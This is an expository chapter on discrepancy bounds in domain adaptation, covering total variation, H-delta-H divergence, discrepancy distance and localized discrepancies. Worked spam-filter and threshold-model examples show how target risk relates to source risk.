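# Discrepancy bounds for learning when training and target distributions differ

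## Risk, loss and the gap between two distributions

A discrepancy bound is an inequality that limits a model's average error on one distribution of data to at most the sum of its average error on another distribution and a measure of how far apart the two are. Statistical learning theory studies how a model fitted to a finite sample will do on new data, and its standard guarantees have no such measure because they assume that training data and later data come from the same distribution. The distributions often differ. For example, a part-of-speech tagger may learn from the few genres of text that somebody paid to annotate and then run on other genres, or an image classifier may learn from generated pictures and then run on photographs.

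This situation is usually called domain adaptation. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, credit the first theoretical analysis of it to a 2007 paper by Shai Ben-David and co-workers. Kulynych and Asoodeh (2026), in *Integral Probability Boundaries*, also point to the same form of inequality in work on fairness, privacy and the alignment of language models.

### Loss, risk, source and target

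*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) opens with the example of a spam filter. A provider trains it on a large collection of email from current users and then installs it for a new user, whose mail looks different. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) gives a version in which one person copies the filter from a work mailbox to a home computer. Emails from friends then start going to the spam folder, because the filter was trained almost entirely on professional mail.

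Each message $x$ has a correct label $y$, which is 1 for spam and 0 for everything else. A model $h$ assigns a label $h(x)$ to each message. The hypothesis class $H$ is the set of models from which the learner chooses, for instance all filters that add up a weight for each word and compare the total with a threshold. A loss function $\ell(h(x), y)$ measures how bad it is to answer $h(x)$ when the correct label is $y$. The simplest is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Losses lie between 0 and 1 unless stated otherwise.

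The source distribution $S$ is the distribution of labelled messages from which the training data come, and the target distribution $T$ is the one on which the filter will run. The risk of a model is its average loss over a distribution:

$$R_S(h)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim S}\,\ell(h(x),y),\qquad R_T(h)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim T}\,\ell(h(x),y).$$

With the 0-1 loss, risk is the error rate. Nobody observes either risk directly, but the provider can calculate the empirical risk, which is the average loss over the messages in the training sample.

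### Changed inputs and changed labels

Each distribution combines how often each input occurs with the rule that links inputs to labels. Either can change without the other. If the new user is a pharmacist, whose legitimate mail is full of drug names, the input frequencies change. If the new user counts newsletters as spam and the old users did not, the labelling rule changes. Redko and colleagues illustrate the first change with detecting spam in one person's mail and then in another's, and the second with detecting spam and then hoaxes in the same mailbox.

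Ben-David and colleagues give each domain its own labelling function, which can take fractional values when an input's label is uncertain, so they don't assume covariate shift, where only the input distribution changes. They require only that some single model do well on both domains.

The distinction matters in practice because unlabelled mail, which is plentiful, can reveal a change in inputs, but somebody has to label messages from the target to detect a change in the labelling rule.

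### The exact gap

For any fixed model,

$$R_T(h)=R_S(h)+\Big(\mathbb{E}_T\big[\ell(h(x),y)\big]-\mathbb{E}_S\big[\ell(h(x),y)\big]\Big).$$

This identity holds without assumptions. Target risk equals source risk plus the difference between two averages of the same function, and all the theory that follows concerns how large that difference can be.

When the inputs form a finite set and both distributions share a labelling rule $f$, the difference is a sum over inputs, which Mohri, in *Domain Adaptation*, a set of lecture slides, writes out:

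$$R_T(h)-R_S(h)=\sum_x \big(T(x)-S(x)\big)\,\ell(h(x),f(x)).$$

Each input contributes to the gap in risk by the change in its probability times the loss of $h$ on that input. An input with zero loss adds nothing, even if it becomes a hundred times more common. For the 0-1 loss, the sum reduces to $T(a)-S(a)$, where $a$ is the error region, the set of inputs on which $h$ is wrong.

If the labelling rules differ, say $f_S$ and $f_T$, a second sum appears:

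$$R_T(h)-R_S(h)=\sum_x \big(T(x)-S(x)\big)\,\ell(h(x),f_T(x))+\sum_x S(x)\big[\ell(h(x),f_T(x))-\ell(h(x),f_S(x))\big].$$

The two sums separate the two kinds of change. Tian's *Lecture 2* (2024) gives each kind its own term in a bound, labelled "covariate shift" and "posterior drift".

This numerical case has three kinds of mail, with shares taken from a small example by Kulynych and Asoodeh, and assumes the following error rates for the filter.

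| Kind of mail | Share under S | Share under T | Filter's error rate | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.01 | −0.003 |
| Newsletters | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Personal | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.20 | +0.060 |

The source risk is 0.037 and the target risk is 0.094. The target risk is higher because the target distribution contains more of the kind of mail the filter already classified poorly, although the filter's error rate has not risen on any kind of mail.

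### From one function to a class of functions

The gap is a single number for a filter fixed before seeing any data, but a trained filter depends on the sample, so its gap can change from one sample to another. Worse, training selects for low loss on $S$, which tends to leave the remaining errors where $S$ puts little probability. The source data don't show whether $T$ puts much probability there.

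Zhang, Zhang and Ye (2013), in *Generalization Bounds for Domain Adaptation*, show where a whole class of functions enters. Let $\hat h$ be the model in $H$ with the lowest source risk and $h_T$ the one with the lowest target risk. (They use sample averages for the source; the argument is the same.) Then

$$R_T(\hat h)-R_T(h_T)=\big[R_T(\hat h)-R_S(\hat h)\big]+\big[R_S(\hat h)-R_S(h_T)\big]+\big[R_S(h_T)-R_T(h_T)\big].$$

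The middle bracket is at most zero, since $\hat h$ minimizes the source risk. The outer brackets are gaps between target and source risk, one for $\hat h$ and one for $h_T$. We can't identify $h_T$ without target labels, and we don't know $\hat h$ until training is over, so we bound both gaps by the largest gap for any model in $H$. The excess target risk from training on the source distribution is therefore at most twice this largest gap.

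The worst gap is the function-class discrepancy, also known as an integral probability metric. For a set of functions $\mathcal F$,

$$D_{\mathcal F}(S,T)=\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\big|\mathbb{E}_S f-\mathbb{E}_T f\big|,$$

where the supremum is the largest value, or the limit if no function attains it. Here $\mathcal F$ contains one function for each model, namely its loss $\ell(h(x),y)$. Other choices of $\mathcal F$ give well-known distances:

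- all functions with values between 0 and 1 give the total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that $S$ and $T$ give to any event;
- functions that change by at most one unit per unit of input give the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability mass must move to turn $S$ into $T$;
- functions of norm at most 1 in a kernel space, a space of functions built from a measure of similarity between inputs, give the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).

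A larger class is safer and usually gives a larger number. Total variation covers every bounded loss, which is why Ben-David and colleagues call it overly strict: it takes the worst case over all measurable sets, when only the sets on which models in $H$ can err matter. They add that nobody can estimate it accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. (Their version carries a factor of 2, so it runs from 0 to 2; the version here stops at 1.)

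The loss class has a drawback of its own, since its functions involve target labels. Mansour and colleagues therefore replace the label by the answer of a second model in $H$:

$$\mathrm{disc}(S,T)=\sup_{h,h'\in H}\big|\mathbb{E}_S\,\ell(h(x),h'(x))-\mathbb{E}_T\,\ell(h(x),h'(x))\big|.$$

This is the discrepancy distance, named partly after discrepancy problems in combinatorics. Unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate it when $H$ is not too rich. It can be zero for two different distributions if the expected loss between any two models in $H$ is the same under both. It also does not detect a change in the labelling rule, so the classical bounds add a further term to account for one.

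Any worst case also discards information. In the mail example the total variation distance is 0.3, so the bound on target risk is 0.037 + 0.3 = 0.337, against a true value of 0.094. Most of that slack is avoidable. Kulynych and Asoodeh ask how large the target average can be *given* the source average. A filter with source risk 0.037 has the highest risk on $T$ if all its errors fall on personal mail. It would then be wrong on 37% of personal mail, and its target risk would be 0.4 × 0.37 = 0.148. The additive bound is loosest when source risk is close to zero, as it usually is for a well-trained model.

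### Density ratios, Lipschitz constants and Rademacher complexity

The density ratio $w(x)=T(x)/S(x)$ is how many times more likely an input is under the target than under the source. It is 4 for personal mail, 1 for newsletters and 4/7 for work mail. Weighting by $w$ turns a source average into a target average, $\mathbb{E}_T f=\mathbb{E}_S[w f]$, so a learner who knew $w$ could correct for changed inputs by weighting each training example by $w(x)$. Some authors use the inverse ratio. The "weight ratio" in the survey by Redko and colleagues, for example, is the smallest ratio of $S$ to $T$.

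The ratio exists only if every event with positive probability under $T$ also has positive probability under $S$. This condition is called coverage or, formally, absolute continuity of $T$ with respect to $S$. In *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026) observe that some image generators, such as generative adversarial networks, map a short random code to a picture. The possible outputs then probably fill a set of lower dimension than real images do, so $S$ gives probability zero to almost everything in $T$. The three researchers find the situation less clear for diffusion models, and they think hardly anyone could verify coverage in realistic settings.

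The Lipschitz constant of a function $f$ is the smallest number $L$ such that the output never changes by more than $L$ times the distance between two inputs, so $|f(x)-f(x')|\le L\,d(x,x')$ for all $x$ and $x'$. On the interval from 0 to 1, $x^2$ has Lipschitz constant 2. A function that jumps has no Lipschitz constant. For example, the 0-1 loss of a classifier on a continuous input jumps at the decision boundary.

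Rademacher complexity concerns the other source of error, the finite sample. Attach a random sign $\sigma_i$, plus or minus 1 with equal chance, to each of $m$ examples $z_i$, and ask how well the best function in the class lines up with the signs:

$$\mathcal R_m(\mathcal F)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac{2}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m\sigma_i f(z_i)\Big].$$

The signs are pure noise, so this measures the capacity of the class to fit noise. A class with one function scores 0. A class of 0-1 losses rich enough to produce every pattern on the sample scores 1. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every model in $H$ satisfies

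$$R_S(h)\le \hat R_S(h)+\mathcal R_m(\mathcal F)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}},$$

where $\hat R_S$ is the empirical risk and $\mathcal F$ the loss class. For 5,000 messages and 95% confidence the last term is 0.017. Nothing in this inequality refers to $T$.

### The even-and-odd example

A small example separates these quantities about as sharply as possible. Let $S$ be uniform on the 500 even multiples of 1/1000 from 0 to 0.998, and $T$ uniform on the 500 odd multiples from 0.001 to 0.999.

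The total variation distance is 1, its maximum, because the event "the input is an even multiple" has probability 1 under $S$ and 0 under $T$. Coverage fails at every point of $T$, so no density ratio exists. Yet the two distributions would be hard to tell apart on a plot. Even and odd multiples alternate, so the numbers of each in any interval differ by at most one. Each point has probability 1/500, so the probabilities of any interval under $S$ and $T$ differ by at most 0.002. Moving every point of $S$ to the right by 0.001 produces $T$, so the averages of a function with Lipschitz constant $L$ under $S$ and $T$ differ by at most $0.001L$.

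Which number matters depends on $H$. Let the true label be 1 below 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and let $H$ contain the threshold models, which predict 1 below some $t$ and 0 otherwise. Each model's errors then fall in an interval. With $t=0.301$, the model is wrong on 99 even multiples and 100 odd ones, so its source risk is 0.198 and its target risk is 0.200. Suppose we add to $H$ a model that is correct on even multiples and wrong on odd ones. Its source risk is 0 and its target risk is 1, so adding it raises the worst gap from 0.002 to 1, even though the distributions are unchanged.

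The construction comes from *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010), where source and target are swapped and the labelling is less favourable: every source point has label 0 and every target point has label 1. Covariate shift still holds, but only trivially, because the distributions share no points and so a single labelling rule can fit both. The threshold model that always predicts 0 is right on every source point and wrong on every target point. The probability of any interval still differs by at most 0.002 between the two distributions, so the discrepancy distance, which ignores labels, stays tiny even though the gap in actual loss is 1.

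### When cheap data help

The gap matters in practice because labelled target data are usually scarce, while source data are plentiful. Suppose the new user has labelled 100 messages and the provider holds a million from other people. For one fixed filter, at 95% confidence, the sampling term above is 0.122 with the hundred messages and 0.0012 with the million. But the guarantee from the million messages must also include the gap between the two distributions, which more source data cannot shrink. On this crude count, the million messages give the better guarantee if the gap is below about 0.12. This compares only the guarantees, and it leaves out the complexity of $H$, which would favour the larger sample further.

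Nor does the learner have to choose one or the other. In their work on learning from different domains, Ben-David and colleagues minimize a weighted average of the two empirical risks,

$$\alpha\,\hat R_T(h)+(1-\alpha)\,\hat R_S(h),$$

with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. When a generator supplies the source data, $1-\alpha$ is the synthetic share, the weight that synthetic data carry in the training loss. Shidani (2025), in *Beyond Real Data*, puts the expected pattern briefly: synthetic data can help when real data are scarce, and too much reliance on them can hurt. The practical question is where help turns into harm, and whether anyone can find that point from the data at hand before training the model.

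## Theorems that take the worst gap over a function class

Without target labels, we can't tell which inputs a model gets wrong under $T$. The earliest bounds for domain adaptation therefore replace the model's actual error region with the worst region in some collection. These bounds differ in the size of the collection and in how they account for labels that change between $S$ and $T$.

For two functions $h$ and $g$ on inputs, write

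$$R_S(h,g)=\mathbb{E}_S\,\ell(h(x),g(x)),\qquad R_T(h,g)=\mathbb{E}_T\,\ell(h(x),g(x)).$$

With the 0-1 loss, which applies until stated otherwise, this is the probability that $h$ and $g$ disagree. The one-argument forms $R_S(h)$ and $R_T(h)$ still compare $h$ with the true labels.

### Total variation

Let $f_S$ and $f_T$ be the labelling rules. Adding and subtracting $R_S(h,f_T)$, the error of $h$ on source inputs judged by the target rule, gives

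$$R_T(h)=R_S(h)+\big[R_S(h,f_T)-R_S(h,f_S)\big]+\big[R_T(h,f_T)-R_S(h,f_T)\big].$$

The first bracket concerns two sets of labels on the same inputs. An answer can be right by one rule and wrong by the other only where the rules differ, so this bracket is at most $R_S(f_S,f_T)$. The second bracket is the difference between two averages of one function with values between 0 and 1, so it is at most the total variation distance $\mathrm{TV}(S,T)$. Hence

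$$R_T(h)\le R_S(h)+\mathrm{TV}(S,T)+R_S(f_S,f_T).$$

If we use $R_T(h,f_S)$ as the intermediate term instead, the last term becomes $R_T(f_S,f_T)$, and we may keep the smaller of the two last terms. This is Theorem 1 of Ben-David and colleagues, except that they use twice the total variation distance, and the factor of two is unnecessary.

Both defects already mentioned arise because the bound holds for any model. Estimation fails because samples from continuous distributions $S$ and $T$ share no inputs. If we draw 1,000 inputs from each, the event "the input is one of the thousand from $S$" has frequency 1 in the first sample and 0 in the second. The total variation distance between the samples is therefore 1, even if $S$ and $T$ are the same distribution. A better estimator can help when the distributions have a known, simple form, but not in general.

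In the even-and-odd example, counting events on which no model in $H$ errs loosens the bound. The threshold model with $t=0.301$ has a target risk of 0.200, but the bound on that risk is 1.198.

### Regions where two models disagree

As in the discrepancy distance, a second model can stand in for the unknown labels. Ben-David and colleagues use only the regions where two models in $H$ disagree. They call the collection of all such regions $H\Delta H$, after the symmetric difference of two sets, and define the $H\Delta H$-divergence

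$$d_{H\Delta H}(S,T)=2\sup_{h,h'\in H}\big|\Pr_S[h(x)\ne h'(x)]-\Pr_T[h(x)\ne h'(x)]\big|.$$

The discrepancy distance $\mathrm{disc}(S,T)$ for the 0-1 loss is half the $H\Delta H$-divergence. It can be estimated from unlabelled samples if the richness of $H$ is limited by a finite VC dimension, meaning that there is a largest number of points that $H$ can label in every possible way.

The theorem needs pairs of models because the regions where a single model predicts 1 can't capture every pattern of errors. A threshold model predicts 1 on an interval that starts at the left end, but its errors can fill an interval in the middle, such as the one from 0.301 to 0.5.

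It also needs one model that does tolerably well on both distributions. Let $h^*$ be the model in $H$ with the smallest sum of source and target risk, and let

$$\lambda=R_S(h^*)+R_T(h^*)$$

be that sum, the joint error. Theorem 2 of Ben-David and colleagues then states that every $h$ in $H$ satisfies

$$R_T(h)\le R_S(h)+\tfrac12 d_{H\Delta H}(S,T)+\lambda.$$

The proof rests on the triangle inequality for the 0-1 loss. If two answers differ, any third answer must differ from at least one of them, so $R(h,g)\le R(h,k)+R(k,g)$ under any distribution. This remains true when one of the three is the true label. Then

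$$\begin{aligned}
R_T(h)&\le R_T(h^*)+R_T(h,h^*)\\
&\le R_T(h^*)+R_S(h,h^*)+\tfrac12 d_{H\Delta H}(S,T)\\
&\le R_T(h^*)+R_S(h)+R_S(h^*)+\tfrac12 d_{H\Delta H}(S,T)\\
&=R_S(h)+\tfrac12 d_{H\Delta H}(S,T)+\lambda.
\end{aligned}$$

The first line uses the triangle inequality under $T$, with $h^*$ between $h$ and the target labels. The second line replaces $T$ with $S$, which adds at most half the divergence because $h$ and $h^*$ both belong to $H$. The third line uses the triangle inequality under $S$, with the source labels between $h$ and $h^*$. The published statement uses the divergence between two unlabelled samples and adds a sampling term.

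In the even-and-odd example, two threshold models disagree on an interval, so half the divergence is 0.002. The model with $t=0.5$ makes no errors on either distribution, so $\lambda=0$ and, by the theorem, no threshold model's target risk exceeds its source risk by more than 0.002. For $t=0.301$, the source risk is 0.198, so the bound is 0.198 + 0.002 = 0.200, which equals the target risk.

### What the joint error pays for

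A change in the labelling rule affects only $\lambda$. Suppose the target rule moves its cut from 0.5 to 0.6 while the source rule keeps its cut at 0.5. Inputs between the cuts, a tenth of the total, now have label 0 under $S$ and 1 under $T$. A threshold model's source and target errors must therefore add up to at least 0.1 wherever it puts its cut, and the smallest possible sum is $\lambda=0.1$.

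The model with $t=0.5$ then has source risk 0 and target risk 0.1, and its bound is 0.102. The model with $t=0.6$ has source risk 0.1 and target risk 0, and its bound is 0.202. The theorem adds the same $\lambda$ whether $h$ fits the source or the target, so $\lambda$ almost exactly covers the increase in risk for the first model but only loosens the bound for the second.

$\lambda$ can be positive even when both distributions share a labelling rule, since $H$ may be unable to express the rule. In an example from Mansour and colleagues, a straight line separates the two classes on all inputs from $T$, but no line separates them on inputs from $S$. Enlarging $H$ can lower $\lambda$, but it also adds pairs of models, so the divergence rises or stays the same. For example, adding the model that is right on even multiples and wrong on odd ones raises half the divergence to 1 and leaves $\lambda$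 at 0 under the original labels.

Nobody can calculate $\lambda$ without target labels. In practice people assume it is small, and when it is large the theorem promises nothing.

### The discrepancy distance and a second bound

Mansour and colleagues extend the argument to any loss that is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, with $\mathrm{disc}(S,T)$ in place of half the divergence. They also choose different reference models. Let $h_S^*$ be the model in $H$ with the lowest source risk and $h_T^*$ the one with the lowest target risk. Their Theorem 8 is

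$$R_T(h)\le R_T(h_T^*)+R_S(h,h_S^*)+\mathrm{disc}(S,T)+R_S(h_S^*,h_T^*).$$

The proof again takes three steps:

$$\begin{aligned}
R_T(h)&\le R_T(h_T^*)+R_T(h,h_T^*)\\
&\le R_T(h_T^*)+R_S(h,h_T^*)+\mathrm{disc}(S,T)\\
&\le R_T(h_T^*)+R_S(h,h_S^*)+R_S(h_S^*,h_T^*)+\mathrm{disc}(S,T).
\end{aligned}$$

The theorem of Mansour and colleagues follows from a triangle inequality under $T$ through $h_T^*$, an exchange of distributions, and a triangle inequality under $S$ through $h_S^*$, in that order. Their printed proof uses $h_S^*$ first, so it ends with $R_T(h_S^*,h_T^*)$, an average under $T$, where the theorem has one under $S$. Both versions are true, but the order matters for one of the narrower discrepancies below.

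Subtracting $R_T(h_T^*)$ from both sides gives a bound on regret, the amount by which the target risk of $h$ exceeds that of the best model in $H$ for the target. Training reduces $R_S(h,h_S^*)$ even when the source labels are too noisy for $R_S(h)$ to get near zero. Theorem 2 counts that noise twice, once in $R_S(h)$ and again in $\lambda$.

Mansour and colleagues show the difference with an extreme case, a class containing a single model $h$. Then $h$ is also $h_S^*$ and $h_T^*$, and the discrepancy distance is zero because a model never disagrees with itself. Theorem 8 reduces to $R_T(h)\le R_T(h)$. Theorem 2 gives

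$$R_T(h)\le 2R_S(h)+R_T(h).$$

For the spam filter with source risk 0.037 and target risk 0.094, the right-hand side is 0.168. It is at least three times the target risk whenever $R_S(h)\ge R_T(h)$. (The paper prints this condition with the inequality reversed.) With only one model to choose, Theorem 8 correctly gives zero regret, but its bound reduces to "target risk is at most target risk", which doesn't help the provider predict how the filter will do.

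Neither bound is always smaller. If $h_S^*=h_T^*$, Theorem 8 is at least as tight, because the triangle inequality gives $R_S(h,h_S^*)\le R_S(h)+R_S(h_S^*)$. If $H$ contains both labelling rules, then $h_S^*$ and $h_T^*$ are those rules and Theorem 8 becomes $R_S(h)+\mathrm{disc}(S,T)+R_S(f_S,f_T)$. Theorem 2 is then at least as tight, because $f_T$ has joint error $R_S(f_S,f_T)$, which $\lambda$ cannot exceed. So Theorem 8 suits a class that fits the labels badly on both distributions, and Theorem 2 suits a rich class when the labelling rule changes between them.

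### Squared loss

Squared loss, the usual choice in regression, does not satisfy the triangle inequality. For example, the loss between the answers 0 and 2 is 4, but the losses between 0 and 1 and between 1 and 2 add up to only 2. The discrepancy distance is still well defined for squared loss, but neither proof works.

A weaker inequality does hold, $(a-c)^2\le 2(a-b)^2+2(b-c)^2$. Using it in the proof of Theorem 2 gives

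$$R_T(h)\le 4R_S(h)+2\,\mathrm{disc}(S,T)+4R_S(h^*)+2R_T(h^*),$$

so a source risk of 0.1 already contributes 0.4.

Mansour and colleagues have a better argument for algorithms that choose a function $h$ from a kernel space by minimizing the empirical risk plus a penalty $\mu\|h\|^2$. Let $\hat h_S$ be the function learned from a source sample, and $\hat h_T$ the function that would be learned from a labelled target sample. Each function minimizes its own objective. Comparing each objective's values at the two functions and adding the results gives $2\mu\|\hat h_S-\hat h_T\|^2 \le 2\,\mathrm{disc}$, where $\mathrm{disc}$ is the discrepancy distance between the two samples. The functions are therefore within $\sqrt{\mathrm{disc}/\mu}$ of each other in norm.

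In a kernel space a small norm means small values everywhere. If the kernel satisfies $K(x,x)\le\kappa^2$, and the loss changes by at most $\sigma$ per unit of change in the prediction, then the losses of the two functions differ by at most

$$\kappa\,\sigma\sqrt{\mathrm{disc}/\mu}$$

at every single input. With $\kappa=\sigma=1$, $\mu=0.1$ and a discrepancy of 0.001, this is 0.1. The argument needs a convex loss, which squared loss is, and no triangle inequality. It does require that $H$ contain the target rule and that the source labels in the sample agree with that rule. The square root is also a real cost, since halving the guarantee takes a discrepancy four times smaller.

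### Taking the maximum over the losses themselves

Each bound so far replaces the labels with a second model's outputs and adds a term to account for the substitution. Zhang and colleagues (2013) use the labels directly. *Generalization Bounds for Representative Domain Adaptation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) extends their approach to several sources combined with some target data. Both papers use the discrepancy $D_{\mathcal F}(S,T)$ over the loss class, which is the largest gap between source and target risk for any model in $H$. Because risk depends on the labels as well as the inputs, this discrepancy compares the joint distributions of the two.

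The bound $R_T(h)\le R_S(h)+D_{\mathcal F}(S,T)$ follows at once, for any loss, with no joint error.

Theorem 2 turns out to be an upper bound on this quantity. Both the discrepancy distance and $\lambda$ stay the same when $S$ and $T$ trade places, so the theorem limits the gap in both directions, and $D_{\mathcal F}(S,T)\le\mathrm{disc}(S,T)+\lambda$. The Zhang papers give a different decomposition,

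$$D_{\mathcal F}(S,T)\le\mathrm{disc}(S,T)+\sup_{h\in H}\big|R_T(h,f_T)-R_T(h,f_S)\big|,$$

in which the last term measures how much the change of labelling rule can alter any model's target risk. To see why, add and subtract $R_T(h,f_S)$. One difference is the last term, and the other is $R_T(h,f_S)-R_S(h,f_S)$.

The discrepancy distance bounds that second difference only if $f_S$ belongs to $H$, which the derivation assumes without stating. If $H$ contains only the spam filter and both distributions share a labelling rule, the discrepancy distance and the labelling term are both 0, but the gap is 0.094 − 0.037 = 0.057, so the version with the labelling term fails. The version with $\lambda$ still holds, since $\lambda$ is 0.131.

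In the other direction, the discrepancy distance can be far too large. Suppose there are four inputs, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, and three models: the true rule $f$, a model $g_1$ that is wrong on $a$ and $c$, and a model $g_2$ that is wrong on $a$ and $d$. Let $S$ be uniform on $a$ and $b$, and $T$ uniform on $c$ and $d$. Both $g_1$ and $g_2$ have risk 0.5 on each distribution, so $D_{\mathcal F}(S,T)=0$ and source risk equals target risk for every model. But $g_1$ and $g_2$ agree on all of $S$, where they make the same mistake, and disagree on all of $T$, so the discrepancy distance is 1. Zhang and colleagues recommend the loss class for this kind of case, in which $H$ contains the source and target labelling rules and these are the same or nearly so.

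The loss-class bound again requires target labels. In a table of published bounds, Redko and colleagues mark the bounds of Ben-David and of Mansour as containing a term that nobody can estimate, and the loss-class bound as having no such term. It avoids the term by including the target labels in the discrepancy.

Mohri and Muñoz Medina use the same quantity, often called the labelled discrepancy or $\mathcal Y$-discrepancy, in *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions* (2012). In their setting, the distribution changes gradually as data arrive, and the learner must decide how far back to go for training examples. Older examples enlarge the sample but come from distributions further from the current one. According to *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024), this analysis requires the learner either to know in advance how much the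 distribution drifts or to have several samples from each distribution along the way.

### Fixing the best source model

The proof of Theorem 2 replaces $T$ with $S$ for only one pair of models, $h$ and $h^*$. Taking the maximum over all pairs ensures that the bound covers this pair, but it can also include pairs of models too inaccurate for any learner to choose. Several later discrepancies fix one model in the pair.

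Kuroki, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Based on Source-guided Discrepancy*, fix $h_S^*$, the best source model, and take the maximum over the other member alone:

$$\mathrm{disc}_{\mathrm{sg}}(S,T)=\sup_{h\in H}\big|R_T(h,h_S^*)-R_S(h,h_S^*)\big|.$$

This is where the order of the steps in Theorem 8 matters. Going through $h_S^*$ first means that the exchange of distributions happens on the pair $h$ and $h_S^*$:

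$$\begin{aligned}
R_T(h)&\le R_T(h,h_S^*)+R_T(h_S^*,h_T^*)+R_T(h_T^*)\\
&\le R_S(h,h_S^*)+\mathrm{disc}_{\mathrm{sg}}(S,T)+R_T(h_S^*,h_T^*)+R_T(h_T^*).
\end{aligned}$$

The extra information needed is the source labels, which the learner already has. The term $R_T(h_S^*,h_T^*)$ still depends on the best target model, so this bound also can't be fully checked without target labels.

The source-guided discrepancy is also much easier to compute. For the 0-1 loss and a class that contains the opposite of each of its models, computing it reduces to an ordinary classification problem, in which each source input has the label that $h_S^*$ assigns and each target input has the opposite label. A classifier that does well on this problem agrees with $h_S^*$ on $S$ and disagrees with it on $T$, which makes the gap large. The source-guided discrepancy is 1 minus the smallest possible sum of the error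 rates on source and target inputs. With the hinge loss, a standard substitute for the 0-1 loss, the computing time grows with the cube of the number of examples. For the discrepancy distance, the best method Kuroki and colleagues could offer was an approximation whose computing time grows with the eighth power of the sum of the number of examples and the number of input dimensions.

People had often avoided that computation by comparing how often a single model predicts 1 under each distribution. In effect, this fixes the second model as the constant 1, regardless of the task. Kuroki and colleagues construct an example in the plane where this simpler measure ranks the worse source first. The two target classes are clouds of points around (−5, −3) and (5, −3). One candidate source has its classes around (−5, −5) and (5, −5), and the other has them around (0, 3) and (2, −3). The simpler measure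 is 0.69 for the first source and 0.49 for the second, so the second appears closer to the target. The source-guided discrepancy reverses the ranking, with 0.27 for the first and 0.49 for the second. A linear classifier trained on the second source is wrong on 49% of the target. One trained on the first makes no errors there, so even 0.27 is high for that source.

### Fixing the model under judgement

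Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Theory and Algorithm for Domain Adaptation*, who are a different group from the loss-class researchers, fix the very model whose target risk is in question. Their disparity discrepancy is

$$d_{h,H}(S,T)=\sup_{h'\in H}\big(R_T(h',h)-R_S(h',h)\big).$$

The maximum is over $h'$ alone because the proof compares $h$ with $h^*$, which is unknown. The proof of Theorem 2, otherwise unchanged, then gives $R_T(h)\le R_S(h)+d_{h,H}(S,T)+\lambda$. The discrepancy has no absolute value because only a rise in disagreement from $S$ to $T$ can increase the target risk. Fixing $h=h_S^*$ recovers the source-guided discrepancy when $H$ contains the opposite of each model.

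This discrepancy needs no labels, but its value depends on $h$. Training with it requires searching for a model with low source risk while using a second model to find the worst disagreement. Zhang and colleagues build this adversarial search into a neural network.

Real classifiers usually give each class a score, and training cares about how clearly the right class wins. Let $s(x,y)$ be the score for label $y$ and $h_s(x)$ the label with the highest score. The margin of $s$ at $(x,y)$ is half the lead of $y$ over its nearest rival. The margin loss is 1 if the margin is zero or negative, 0 if it is at least some chosen $\rho$, and falls in a straight line in between. Write $R^\rho_S(s)$ and $R^\rho_T(s)$ for its averages. To compare two scoring functions, let $R^\rho_S(s',s)$ and $R^\rho_T(s',s)$ be the average margin losses of $s'$ when the predictions of $s$ serve as labels. The margin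 disparity discrepancy is

$$d^\rho_s(S,T)=\sup_{s'}\big(R^\rho_T(s',s)-R^\rho_S(s',s)\big).$$

The roles of $s'$ and $s$ are not interchangeable, and the margin loss does not obey the triangle inequality. The bound still holds because each step needs less than that. Let $s^*$ have the smallest sum of margin losses on the two distributions, $\lambda_\rho$. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
R_T(h_s)&\le R^\rho_T(s^*)+R^\rho_T(s^*,s)\\
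&\le R^\rho_T(s^*)+R^\rho_S(s^*,s)+d^\rho_s(S,T)\\
&\le R^\rho_T(s^*)+R^\rho_S(s^*)+R_S(h_s)+d^\rho_s(S,T).
\end{aligned}$$

The first line uses the triangle inequality for the 0-1 loss, then the fact that the margin loss is never smaller than the 0-1 loss. The last line follows from considering each source example separately. If $h_s$ is right, its prediction is the true label, so $s^*$ has the same margin loss against both. If $h_s$ is wrong, the margin loss is at most 1, which is the 0-1 loss of $h_s$ on that example. The published bound has the larger $R^\rho_S(s)$ in place of $R_S(h_s)$.

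The bound also requires choosing the margin $\rho$. A larger margin reduces the part of the bound that comes from finite samples, but makes a low margin loss on the source harder to reach.

### Keeping only models that do well on the source

Zhang, Long and colleagues (2020), in *On Localized Discrepancy for Domain Adaptation*, fix neither member of the pair. They restrict both to the models with source risk at most $r$, a set they call $H_r$:

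$$\mathrm{disc}_{H_r}(S,T)=\sup_{h,h'\in H_r}\big(R_T(h,h')-R_S(h,h')\big).$$

If $r$ is larger than $\lambda$, then $h^*$ belongs to $H_r$, because its source risk is at most $\lambda$. For any $h$ in $H_r$, the exchange of distributions then involves only $h$ and $h^*$, which are both in $H_r$, so $R_T(h)\le R_S(h)+\mathrm{disc}_{H_r}(S,T)+\lambda$.

The extra knowledge needed is an upper limit on $\lambda$, which is hard to justify without target labels. If $r$ is too small, the restricted class may exclude $h^*$, and the bound then holds only with the joint error of that class, which may be larger. A larger $r$ is safer but brings bad models back into the class.

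An example with threshold models shows how much this can help. The class contains each threshold model and its opposite, and the true threshold is 0.5. One distribution is uniform from 0 to 1, and the other from 0.45 to 0.55. The localized row uses $r=0.02$.

| Discrepancy | Maximum over | Narrow source, wide target | Wide source, narrow target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrepancy distance | all pairs in $H$ | 0.90 | 0.90 |
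| Source-guided, labelled, or disparity for the true rule | one model in $H$ | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Localized | pairs in $H_r$ | 0 | 0.36 |

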